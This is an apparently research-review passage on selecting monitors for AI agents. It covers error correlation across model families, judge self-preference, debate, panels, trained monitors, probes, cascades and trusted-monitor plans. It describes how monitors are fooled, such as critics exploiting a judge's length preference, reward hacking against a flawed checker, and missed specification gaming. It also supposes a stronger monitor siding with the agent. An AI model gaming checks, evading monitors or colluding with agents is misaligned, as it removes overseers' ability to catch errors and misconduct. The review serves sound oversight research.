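Developers rarely have an answer key for an agent's work, so they need other ways to estimate how many mistakes two models share. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and developers can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

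This check gives only a minimum count of shared errors. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. The check reveals only those 6. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers can't be told apart from correct ones without knowing which claim is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It would probably reveal least for a capable monitor, which seldom contradicts itself.

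Another method needs no test questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. At the same level of capability, pairs whose responses shared less structure chose the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22, and they have not yet tested it on agents that use tools. A developer could use the method to narrow down a list of candidate monitors, but would still have to test them on the agent's actual mistakes.

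## Does a monitor from a different model family see more?

A monitor from another model family usually catches somewhat more than one from the agent's own family, partly because it is less likely to approve the agent's work. It is much less clear whether its blind spots differ from the agent's. In the study that tests this most directly, the number of false claims that both models accepted was almost as high for two models from different families as for two from the same family.

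A monitor can pass an agent's error because it is lenient or because it has a blind spot. Using a monitor from a different model family should reduce leniency towards work that looks familiar, but it removes a blind spot only if the new monitor has knowledge that the agent lacks.

### What a check adds

To compare verifiers, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a measure called verifier gain. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all the agent's answers that are right:

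verifier gain = at / [at + (1 − a)f] − a

Here a is the agent's accuracy, t is the share of its right answers that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of its wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, that adds 12, and 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, that adds 24, and only 69% are right. The gain over the agent's own accuracy falls from 22 points to 9, although the verifier accepts the same number of right answers.

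The gain also depends on how many errors the agent makes. If it is right 95% of the time, the better of these two verifiers adds only about 3 points.

Lu and colleagues derive the measure for an agent that retries without limit until the verifier accepts an answer, so it is a ceiling on what retrying can achieve. If an agent always solves 60% of its problems and never solves the rest, a perfect verifier has a gain of 40 points, but retrying will never produce another right answer. Even so, the measure predicted the real improvement from retrying across 144 pairings of small models, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

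### Checking oneself, a relative or an outsider

The study covers nine tasks and 37 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Three tasks are program-generated puzzles: Sudoku, logic formulas and matrix multiplication. The other six test mathematics, common sense, science and social science. The main comparison uses 21 models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Each verifier received a question and a proposed answer, wrote out its reasoning, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

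Verifiers helped most when they checked models from other families, less when they checked other models in their own family, and least when they checked themselves. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more accurate verifiers overall. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family than weaker solvers did, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

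Part of this pattern could arise without any family effect. A model that checks itself is checking an agent of equal strength. When a strong model checks other families, many of the agents are much weaker, so there are more errors to remove. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker agents' errors are also easier to spot. A fairer test would give the same agent's answers to verifiers of equal strength from different families.

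Some of the families are also related. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so three of the four families in the main comparison have Qwen origins. If a shared origin makes models more alike, an unrelated verifier might do better than these results suggest.

Lu and colleagues also measured how closely two models' solutions resembled each other. Among 108 pairings across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from agents whose solutions were more like their own, and helped less. This fits leniency towards familiar text and shared blind spots equally well, since two models' solutions also look alike when they contain the same mistakes.

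A second, fairer version of this test compared verifiers of the same agent by measuring how predictable each found the agent's text relative to the others. Verifiers again accepted more wrong answers from an agent when they found its text more predictable than other verifiers did. The agent's strength cannot explain this result, but the result could still arise if some verifiers both find all text more predictable and are more lenient in general.

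Checking helped most in mathematics, Sudoku and logic, where a verifier can test an answer against rules. Checking a completed Sudoku grid, for example, is much easier than filling one in. For factual questions, checking an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it, so a verifier from another family can help only where it has knowledge the agent lacks.

### Why reasoning models gain little from checking themselves

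Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training to see how it affected their ability to check answers. The training improved problem-solving by an average of 8.2% in the Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% in the Qwen3 models. Yet the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work. They became more useful for checking answers from other model families, especially the Qwen3 models.

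The researchers suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer. An error that a model missed in that check is likely to survive a second check by the same model. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The search didn't measure whether the checks succeeded, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

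Training also leaves fewer errors for any verifier to remove, so self-checking can help less even if the model has not become more biased toward its own answers. Either way, a developer can expect little improvement from having a strong reasoning model check its own answers.

### Separating family preference from quality

*Play Favorites* found family preference in some judges but not others. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that comparisons that look for this preference can easily mislead. They had judges from four open-weight families choose between answers to 194 open-ended requests. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers.

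The obvious way to measure family preference is to compare how often a judge chooses its own family with how often it chooses the others. But a judge from a strong family will score highly on this measure just by recognising good answers. Awuni and colleagues instead hold the family under review fixed and change the judge:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

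Support is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to a family, with ties counting as half. The table shows both measures in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |
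| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased toward their own models' answers. Because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, the obvious measure of bias makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair.

Remaining differences in quality do not seem to explain the preference. Two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and adding their verdicts to the statistical model did not shrink the family effect. But the two people agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs, so they may have missed differences that the judges noticed.

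Familiarity explains more of the family effect. Each token of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as a token from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that familiarity may not cause 61% of the effect, since something else could make text more predictable to a judge and also make the judge rate it more favorably.

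The measured preference may also be too small. The judges reversed their verdict in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places, and the researchers counted every reversal as a tie, which removes any family preference from those comparisons. The average preference was 6.7 points overall, but 21 points in the cases where the verdict stayed the same. Those cases are not a random sample, though, so the true figure could be different.

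A preference of this size can change results. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across the four families. Other faults in the judges account for some of these differences. For example, a Gemma judge working alone differed from the balanced panel in 58% of comparisons, largely because it tended to pick whichever answer came first.

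For a monitor, this is evidence of mild leniency towards related models. The requests had no single right answer, and a judge that tends to prefer a related model's answer when both answers are acceptable might still reject a clear violation by that model.

### A test that found no advantage for relatives

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found no sign that a monitor did better when it came from the same family as the model that wrote the text it was judging. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal activations in English. Denamganaï tested whether a monitor could use these descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from up to eight false ones that differed in one or two details. A small Qwen model wrote all the accounts, so Denamganaï checked whether a Qwen monitor would find the true one more often than a DeepSeek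 monitor would. The scores below are AUCs.

| What the judge read | Task | Qwen judge | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the activations | Reject altered versions of the true account | 0.605 | 0.615 |
| Description of the activations | Reject accounts of other conversations | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| The conversation itself | Reject altered versions of the true account | 0.988 | 0.999 |

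The Qwen judge did slightly worse every time. A judge running on the model that wrote the accounts also did no better than DeepSeek.

This counts against the idea that a model from the same family has special insight into a model's text. It is weaker evidence about leniency, because the same Qwen model wrote both the true and the false accounts, so a judge that favored Qwen's writing would have favored them all equally. Two of the three comparisons also left little room for a difference between the judges. Both were almost perfect when they could see the conversation. When they had only the descriptions, neither was good at rejecting altered accounts, and DeepSeek scored 0.563 even when Denamganaï gave it the description of a different conversation.

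Denamganaï also tested whether a monitor from a different family is at a disadvantage. The test used two autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, and compared the components that turn descriptions back into activations. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's component did as well as Qwen's. On Gemma's descriptions, Qwen's component did worse than Gemma's, but it did better than Gemma's once the true accounts had been reworded. So a monitor from another family may sometimes miss meaning that one from the same family would catch, but these tests do not show a consistent disadvantage.

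### Do different families find different errors?

A monitor can miss errors because of blind spots as well as leniency. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examines blind spots more directly by recording which errors each reviewer found. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the results, and a program matched their findings to the 150 planted errors.

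Song measures overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that either found. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% to 62%, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Starting a new conversation made less difference than changing the model, since Claude's reviews in the original conversation and in a fresh one overlapped by 60%.

Because Claude and GPT-5.4 find different errors, one review by each found more of the 150 errors (85, or 57%) than two reviews by Claude (64, or 43%). Single reviews varied a good deal, and Claude found 56 errors in its best run and 29 in its worst. But even the weakest pairing of Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews found more than the strongest pair of Claude reviews.

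But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from adding a stronger model, whatever its family. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak model from a different family, brought no clear benefit. Its F1 scores were 24% and 27%, depending on its instructions, compared with 29% for Claude in a fresh conversation.

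The two models often found the same errors. In the runs behind the 57% figure, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, compared with about 24 expected if every error had been equally easy to find and the models had worked independently. Presumably some errors were easier for both models to find, and both were likely to miss the others.

Whether a monitor from another family did better also depended on the material. GPT-5.4 scored 41% to 42% on tutorials, compared with 25% for Claude, but 30% to 37% on code, compared with 41% for Claude. About 9% of the outside monitors' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the monitor wrongly claimed that a feature or tool linked to Claude did not exist.

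Two features of the design limit what the test can show about model families. In the runs behind the 57% figure, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, but the matching program compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. More importantly, Claude had planted the errors itself, so it had the knowledge to recognise them and probably overlooked them through inattention. By design, the test included none of the errors that matter most for a blind spot, which are those Claude would make without realising.

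### Less correlated errors, almost as many shared ones

Gorbett and colleagues also used their true and false claims to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. None of the models had written the claims, so leniency towards text from a model in the same family could not affect the result. The verdicts came from two kinds of probe on the models' activations.

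| Kind of probe | Pair of models | Correlation between errors | False claims that both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on average activations | same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Based on average activations | different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Models from different families made less correlated errors than models from the same family, which agrees with the same-company effect that Kim and colleagues found. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell by less than a percentage point with one probe and rose slightly with the other.

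The overlap between an agent's errors and its monitor's depends on their error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. Suppose an agent and a monitor from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both accept 9.8% of the claims, so the monitor misses about half of the agent's errors. With an equally accurate monitor from another family and a correlation of 0.26, the overlap would fall to 8.2%. But if the new monitor accepts 26% of false claims, the overlap is 9.8% again, so switching monitors doesn't reduce the number of missed errors.

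The sample happened to put mixed pairs at a disadvantage. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those two models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement in mixed pairs fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one probe and stayed at 8.4% with the other. The remaining difference between mixed and same-family pairs disappeared when the researchers compared models of similar size.

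Differences between individual pairs were far larger, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets. Choosing the two models with the least correlated errors could even increase false agreement. On a set of simple factual statements, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, while the best pair jointly accepted 0.6%. The least correlated models were also weaker, and their extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of their independence.

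These results are strong evidence about shared knowledge, but they come from probes rather than written verdicts. Judging a fixed claim is also simpler than reading an agent's argument for a wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's text, and using a monitor from a different family could help more in that case.

### When changing family helps

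There is better evidence that using a monitor from a different family reduces leniency than that it removes blind spots. Awuni and colleagues found that every family they tested favored related models, even after correcting for quality. Lu and colleagues found larger gains across families, but we can't tell from their design whether these came from less leniency, fewer shared mistakes or weaker agents. When Gorbett and colleagues removed leniency from the test, most of the advantage of a different family disappeared. The lower error correlations between families show that some blind spots do differ, but many false claims seem to mislead models of every family.

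Changing family is therefore most promising when the new monitor is at least as accurate as the old one, and the old one is the agent itself or a closely related model. It makes little sense to accept a much weaker monitor just because it comes from a different family. Monitors from different developers can still make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found with three frontier judges.

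A developer can find out which problem a monitor has by asking it to do the agent's task without seeing the agent's work. If the monitor gets the right answer but then approves the agent's wrong one, it could have caught the error, and a monitor from another family may be less easily swayed by the agent's work. If the monitor makes the same mistake as the agent, as Jin and colleagues' verifiers usually did, the developer needs a model that gets that kind of task right, and its family matters much less.

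This test works only for honest mistakes. None of these five studies compared families on deliberate misconduct, so a developer worried about that would have to test both monitors on real or staged violations.

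## Can debate, panels or special training make up for an unreliable monitor?

Debate, panels and special training can all help, but mostly when the monitor is fairly capable or the developer knows what to look for. The evidence so far does not show that any of them makes a weak monitor reliable on unfamiliar misbehaviour.

### Monitoring strategies

*No One Monitor Fits All* (2026), a workshop paper, tested five models with five monitoring strategies on two types of agent task. In direct monitoring, the model reads the agent's transcript and gives a verdict. Other strategies used interrogation or debate. In a blind debate, the judge reads the debaters' arguments but not the transcript.

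The best strategy depended on the model and the type of task. GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31, so its baseline was at most 0.69. GPT-4o-mini gained less with any strategy. The pattern is loose, with only five models, but it suggests that a strategy helps most when the monitor is good enough to use it but not so good that it needs no help.

Blind debate, in which the judge doesn't see the transcript, had the best average result across the models. On reward hacking tasks, the agent's reasoning could mislead judges that read it, and hiding the transcript removes that danger. This fits the less-is-more effect in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* But a judge in a blind debate can't find a suspicious step unless one of the debaters mentions it.

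### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Debate is meant to help a judge that overlooks errors in a stronger model's work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the consultancy condition, the judge read the answer and the strong model's defence of it. In the debate condition, another copy of the strong model also reviewed the answer, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its view.

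The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy, measured by macro-F1. This averages a judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
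|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which pairs benefited, because it was 9 points for both the larger Qwen pair, which gained a lot, and the GPT-OSS pair, which gained almost nothing.

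In one GPT-OSS case, the critic pointed out that the proposed program failed when the input was zero. The judge then drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program treating zero as a special case, and it rejected the objection with high confidence. By contrast, a judge that benefited from debate worked through the critic's counterexample, found it correct, and changed its verdict.

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals that followed the critic's first message in the three successful pairings, the judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit of debate by asking another model for one critique.

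The gains may be smaller in practice. Consultancy is a weak baseline because hearing only one side can make a judge more likely to accept the answer. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank when the judge had a simpler prompt, though it remained statistically significant. The test also used single answers with known solutions, not long records of an agent's work.

### Debate during training

An unreliable judge does more damage when developers train a model on its verdicts, because the model can learn to trigger the judge's mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that the model could exploit sometimes ruined it. In one experiment the review describes, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared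 with 85.6% without that error.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution.

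Without the critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge kept this ability for much longer with the critic, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The stability matters more than the two-point gain at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

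Debate also introduced a new kind of judging error. In early trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limiting objections to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it also kept critics from fully explaining valid objections. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict the critic. They describe a similar study by another group in which critics learned to win with spurious objections.

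A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the model rebut the critic made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though they made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' test of fixed answers.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of judges can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but it helps less when the judges share mistakes.

Suppose n judges give scores that vary by the same amount, with variance s², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average score is:

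s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent judges has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and can never exceed it.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
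| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |

Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the source of the two-vote figure that Gupta and Joshi cite. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the average correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 effective votes. The panel had between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes on three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other, such as whether one follows from another.

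The next table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member. The last column shows the panel's estimated accuracy if the judges had made their mistakes independently.

| Test | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentences) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (responses) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

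The best judge matched or beat the panel every time, but a developer needs labelled cases to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the panel beat the nine judges' average of 67.5%, so it was a better choice than a judge picked at random.

Some of the models' apparent errors on the sentence tests may not be real. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, and the models may share a reasonable minority view. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models provided a similar number of effective votes on RewardBench, which has fixed labels.

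Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel fell to 1.93 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so no voting rule could have got those right. With one exception, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The exception, an unstable method, did better on RewardBench but worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Gupta and Joshi also found a study in which accounting for correlations did help, so the evidence on such methods is mixed.

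These were short classification tasks, and errors may be less correlated when monitors read long transcripts. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) does recommend some panels in its guidance on choosing monitors. One pairs Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 Nano for $0.044 per case, even though Apollo describes GPT-5.4 Nano as rarely useful by itself. A weak monitor can be worth adding if it catches cases the other monitor misses.

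A panel of monitors could also flag a run whenever any member does, instead of taking a majority vote. To find out whether the extra members help, a developer has to compare the panel with its best member at the same false alarm rate.

### Training a monitor on known misbehaviour

A developer can also train a monitor on labelled examples. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 153,581 labelled examples of safety violations and sycophancy. They left out specification gaming, in which an agent exploits gaps in the checks on its work, to see whether the training would carry over to it.

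The table shows results for two kinds of test case. The last column again gives the implied distance between the bell curves for good and bad responses, where larger is better.

| Training examples | Safety violations in code: misses, false alarms | Specification gaming in code: misses, false alarms | Implied distance, specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59%, 29% | 49%, 35% | 0.4 |
| Safety violations in code | 0%, 3% | 86%, 6% | 0.5 |
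| Sycophancy in answers to questions | 21%, 67% | 7%, 89% | 0.2 |
| Sycophancy in reasoning problems, without reasoning traces | 61%, 31% | 41%, 27% | 0.8 |
| All the training data | 0%, 2% | 70%, 7% | 1.0 |

After training on safety violations in code, the monitor missed no new cases of the same kind and raised few false alarms. But it missed 86% of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before training. Even with all the training data, it still missed 70%.

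The false alarm rates show that training on safety violations made the monitor much less likely to flag specification gaming but hardly affected its ability to recognise it. After training on all the data, the monitor was probably better at recognising specification gaming than before. If the untrained model had flagged only 7% of good responses, the bell curves imply that it would have missed about 86% of the bad ones, not 70%.

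This does little to help an operator whose monitor answers only yes or no, because that monitor has no adjustable threshold. And a monitor with an implied distance of 1.0 still performs poorly at any threshold. But training on examples of sycophancy in reasoning problems did carry over to specification gaming in code, where it reduced both misses and false alarms.

The pattern was similar when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, so it isn't unique to the smallest model. It's unclear whether a much larger model would generalise better. For now, training is a good way to enforce a rule if the developer has many examples, but relying on it to catch tricks that nobody has seen is risky.

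### Probes and simple text classifiers

Some detectors don't rely on a language model's judgment. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 monitors with probes of a model's internal activations and with a text classifier based on word frequencies. Each of the nine tasks was to infer something about a model from its reasoning, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. The probes or the text classifier did best on six of them.

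The probes' largest advantage was in predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. They had AUCs above 0.90, even when their training data came from different subjects. The GPT-5.2 monitors nearly always predicted that the model would stop, although it did so in only half of the cases.

The comparison favoured the simpler detectors in two ways. The researchers deliberately looked for tasks on which the GPT-5.2 monitor fell short, to encourage better methods. They also trained the probes and text classifier on labelled examples, often thousands per task, while the GPT-5.2 monitors received only a description or a handful of examples. Separately, most of the tasks involved predicting or explaining a model's behaviour rather than detecting misconduct.

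Thresholds also explain some of the differences. The main score was the share of positive cases a detector caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it passed, so guessing gives 0.25 and answering yes to everything gives 0. On a task about whether Gemma 3 27B would issue a command to delete itself, the linear probe scored much higher than the GPT-5.2 monitors that gave confidence ratings, but their AUCs were similar, which means the monitors ranked the cases about as well as the probe but had poor thresholds.

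Probes could have the same problem on unfamiliar material. In one task, detectors had to predict from a model's reasoning whether it would later report more or less confidence than usual. Probes trained on ethical dilemmas scored close to zero on mathematics puzzles, although one still had an AUC of 0.6.

Probes are most promising where the agent's text leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. They require access to the agent's activations, which its developer has but an ordinary customer does not. A text classifier doesn't need that access and takes almost no compute to run, but it needs labelled examples and can end up detecting a habit of wording instead of the behaviour itself.

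### Using a cheap checker first

Running a good monitor on every case is expensive, so developers often use a cascade, in which a cheaper model checks every case and passes some to a stronger one. This reduces cost but doesn't improve accuracy, and the cheaper model's mistakes can go unnoticed in the cases it doesn't pass on.

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied a cascade in which a small model answered mathematics questions and a verifier either accepted each answer or passed the question to a stronger model. As in Zhou and colleagues' study, a stronger model's errors were harder to catch. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the verifier, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. The increase levelled off among the largest models.

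A stronger verifier largely fixed this. On a harder set of problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was wrong 39% of the time. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of those wrong answers, or about 16% of all answers. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers, or about 2% of all answers.

But GPT-4.1 sent 46% of the questions on to the larger model, and Rajput and colleagues argue that this cancels the savings the cascade was supposed to provide. The verifier's mistakes account for only a small part of that cost, because the small model got 39% of the questions wrong and even a perfect verifier would have sent those on. GPT-4.1 also rejected roughly 15% of the correct answers.

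The researchers then trained the small model on the stronger model's answers to the questions that the verifier had rejected, but the small model got worse. The system's own estimate of its error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The estimate came from the same verifier that had accepted the wrong answers, so it could not count them as errors. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

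In a cascade of monitors, the stronger monitor checks only the runs that the cheap one flags, so the cheap monitor's threshold for flagging should be low. Suppose the cheap monitor's scores for good and bad runs form bell curves with means two standard deviations apart, and the stronger monitor costs 20 times as much per run.

| Good runs the cheap monitor passes on | Most misbehaviour the cascade can catch | Cost, compared with the cheap monitor alone |
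|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 2 times |
| 20% | 88% | 5 times |
| All of them, with no filtering | whatever the strong monitor catches | 21 times |

At the 20% setting, the cascade costs about a quarter as much as running both monitors on everything, but even a perfect second monitor could not raise the catch rate above 88%.

### Choosing a monitor

Buyers should compare monitors by their miss rates at a false alarm rate their reviewers can handle. If an agent completes 10,000 runs a day and reviewers can examine 50 false alarms, the monitor can flag no more than 0.5% of good runs. Setting a threshold that strict takes a lot of data, because only ten of every 2,000 good runs would score above it. The monitor should also return a score with many possible values, not just a yes-or-no verdict.

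The test cases should come from the buyer's own tasks and from the agent that the monitor will watch. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on a model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because a checker's errors can change as the model improves. They also recommend trying to fool the checker; some judges in the studies they reviewed approved a response that contained only a colon.

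Real violations are rare, so the buyer will usually have to stage some. The staged violations should include actions that look ordinary but break the buyer's rules, and the runs without violations should include actions that look suspicious but are allowed. If a monitor catches 80% of 50 staged violations, its true catch rate on similar cases could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. If it catches 80% of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 86%.

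Price is a poor guide to performance. Apollo Research lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the single judges that other models beat outright. A panel, debate or cascade should go through the same test as a single monitor, with its total cost included, because a better single monitor may perform as well for less money.

After deployment, people should also read a random sample of the runs the monitor did not flag. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the unflagged runs could still be bad. A sample of that size is enough to expose a monitor that misses common problems, but not one that misses a violation occurring once in 10,000 runs. For rare violations, the buyer has to keep staging new ones and checking whether the monitor catches them.

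## What does this mean for oversight plans that rely on trusted monitors?

Plans that rely on a trusted monitor usually have to give up some capability, because the models that are easiest to trust tend to be older and weaker, and weaker monitors tend to catch less. Developers could try to avoid this trade-off by having each generation of models check the next, or by having strong models debate in front of a weaker judge. Both ideas have had some success in tests, but neither has worked reliably.

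### What the plan assumes

A trusted monitor is one that its overseers judge unlikely to work against them. A plan that relies on one assumes four things:

1. Some available model is trustworthy.
2. That model can recognise the failures that matter.
3. Its mistakes differ from the agent's.
4. All of this stays true as agents improve.

To trust a monitor, a developer needs evidence that it isn't hostile and also that it is reliable in the setup where it will work. Khullar and colleagues found that models were more lenient towards actions they had just taken, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

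The evidence that monitors can recognise failures is strongest when a capable monitor watches a less capable agent, as in METR's tests. The evidence is weaker for misbehaviour that nobody told the agent to carry out, which Duzan and Stickland's monitor often missed.

Having a monitor that makes different mistakes from the model it watches matters most for catching unintentional errors, but Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges made strongly correlated errors even though they came from three companies. For deliberate misconduct, the plan depends more on whether the monitor reports what it detects.

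The assumption that monitors will work as well when agents improve looks weakest. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers rejected far fewer wrong answers from strong agents than from weak ones, and Li's fixed judges accepted more failed patches as coding agents got better. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

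### The trade-off between trust and capability

Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows why an older model is easier to trust. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run and score parts of the newer model's safety tests. It trusted them mainly because staff had spent dozens of hours reviewing the output these models produced as evaluators. Opus 4.5 had also behaved as expected in real use, and it was poor at scheming subtly when testers tried to get it to.

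A new model has no track record in real use, and a more capable one may be better at hiding bad behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that even consistent behaviour before and after release does not by itself rule out a model that evades detection every time, though it considers this unlikely given its other evidence.

A simple calculation shows when a developer should prefer the stronger monitor. Suppose a weak, trusted monitor misses 40% of deliberate misconduct. A stronger one misses 15% if it is honest, but misses everything if it sides with the agent. If the chance of that is p, the stronger monitor's overall miss rate is:

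15% + 85% × p

The stronger monitor is better when p is below about 29% and worse when p is above that. It misses 23.5% at p = 10% and 57.5% at p = 50%.

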